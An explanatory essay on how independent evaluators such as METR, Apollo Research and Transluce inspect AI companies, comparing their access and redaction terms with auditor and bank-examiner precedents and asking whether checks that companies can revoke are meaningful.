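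Elections and limits on rulers seem to reduce state violence, though perhaps only when they are strong. The political scientists Christian Davenport and David Armstrong compared countries between 1976 and 1996 and found that governments were less likely to kill, torture and imprison their opponents only above a fairly high level of democracy. Below that level, becoming somewhat more democratic made little difference. This is a correlation, and it may also be easier for peaceful countries to be democratic.

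### Inspectors who can publish

How well inspection works depends greatly on who hires the inspector. Factories in Gujarat, in western India, had to have private auditors measure their pollution, but the factories chose and paid these auditors. In a two-year experiment with nearly 500 factories, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned randomly chosen auditors to some of the factories. A central fund paid the new auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors chosen by the factories had regularly reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. The new auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they inspected then polluted less.

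AI companies still choose their own inspectors. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture.

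A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe their terms in detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
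|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use, for four months | Selected models and records, for six weeks |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May the evaluator discuss the redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they affected its conclusions |

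Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one of the problems in Gujarat, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a thread in which Apollo quotes this term. Mowshowitz is glad that the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow them, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

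Anthropic's terms look better as written, but redaction can still remove a lot. Three weeks after the terms were announced, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence were missing. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

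A House of Commons committee asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted there was a case for not publishing the material but said this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

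The companies have good reasons to want some control. Anthropic says that some of the information could help malicious people, and White wrote that the redacted material could speed up other AI developers. If Anthropic is right that the race is already too fast, publishing its best methods would make things worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the companies also worry about evaluators taking secrets to a competitor. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) lists time to fix problems before publication among OpenAI's principles, and such a delay makes sense for a security hole that hackers could use.

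But these reasons for secrecy don't show that the company should decide what stays secret. An independent official with a security clearance could decide instead. Byrne's committee may not be the best place for such material, since politicians sometimes leak, but his argument is sound.

### Checks that the company can take back

A check that a company can revoke can fail when it is most needed. Similarly, a man who expects to drink too much at a party gains little protection by giving his car keys to a friend who has promised to return them whenever he asks. While the company and its inspector agree, the inspector doesn't restrain the company, and once they disagree about something important, the company has a reason to end the arrangement. An inspector who knows this may also soften a report to keep his access.

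A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also noted that METR admits some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners have less freedom to publish than METR does, because their findings are usually confidential. But a bank can't remove them, and their regulators can order it to change its practices.

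Revocable checks have some use. A company that revoked METR's access would have to explain itself to customers, staff and journalists, and Amodei made this more embarrassing for Anthropic by promising the access in public, but a company can survive embarrassment. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. Governments have mostly watched. When an MP asked whether ministers had discussed American proposals for a power to halt AI development, the reply in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) mentioned general talks with the United States and said the government was "closely monitoring" new models.

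Proposed pacing laws would give governments more power than this, but for now the companies set their own pace. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

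The small figure is not surprising, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and its competitors had not agreed to wait. The six weeks may still be worthwhile if they make the model harder to steal or easier to control. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can decide for itself in January whether it has waited long enough.
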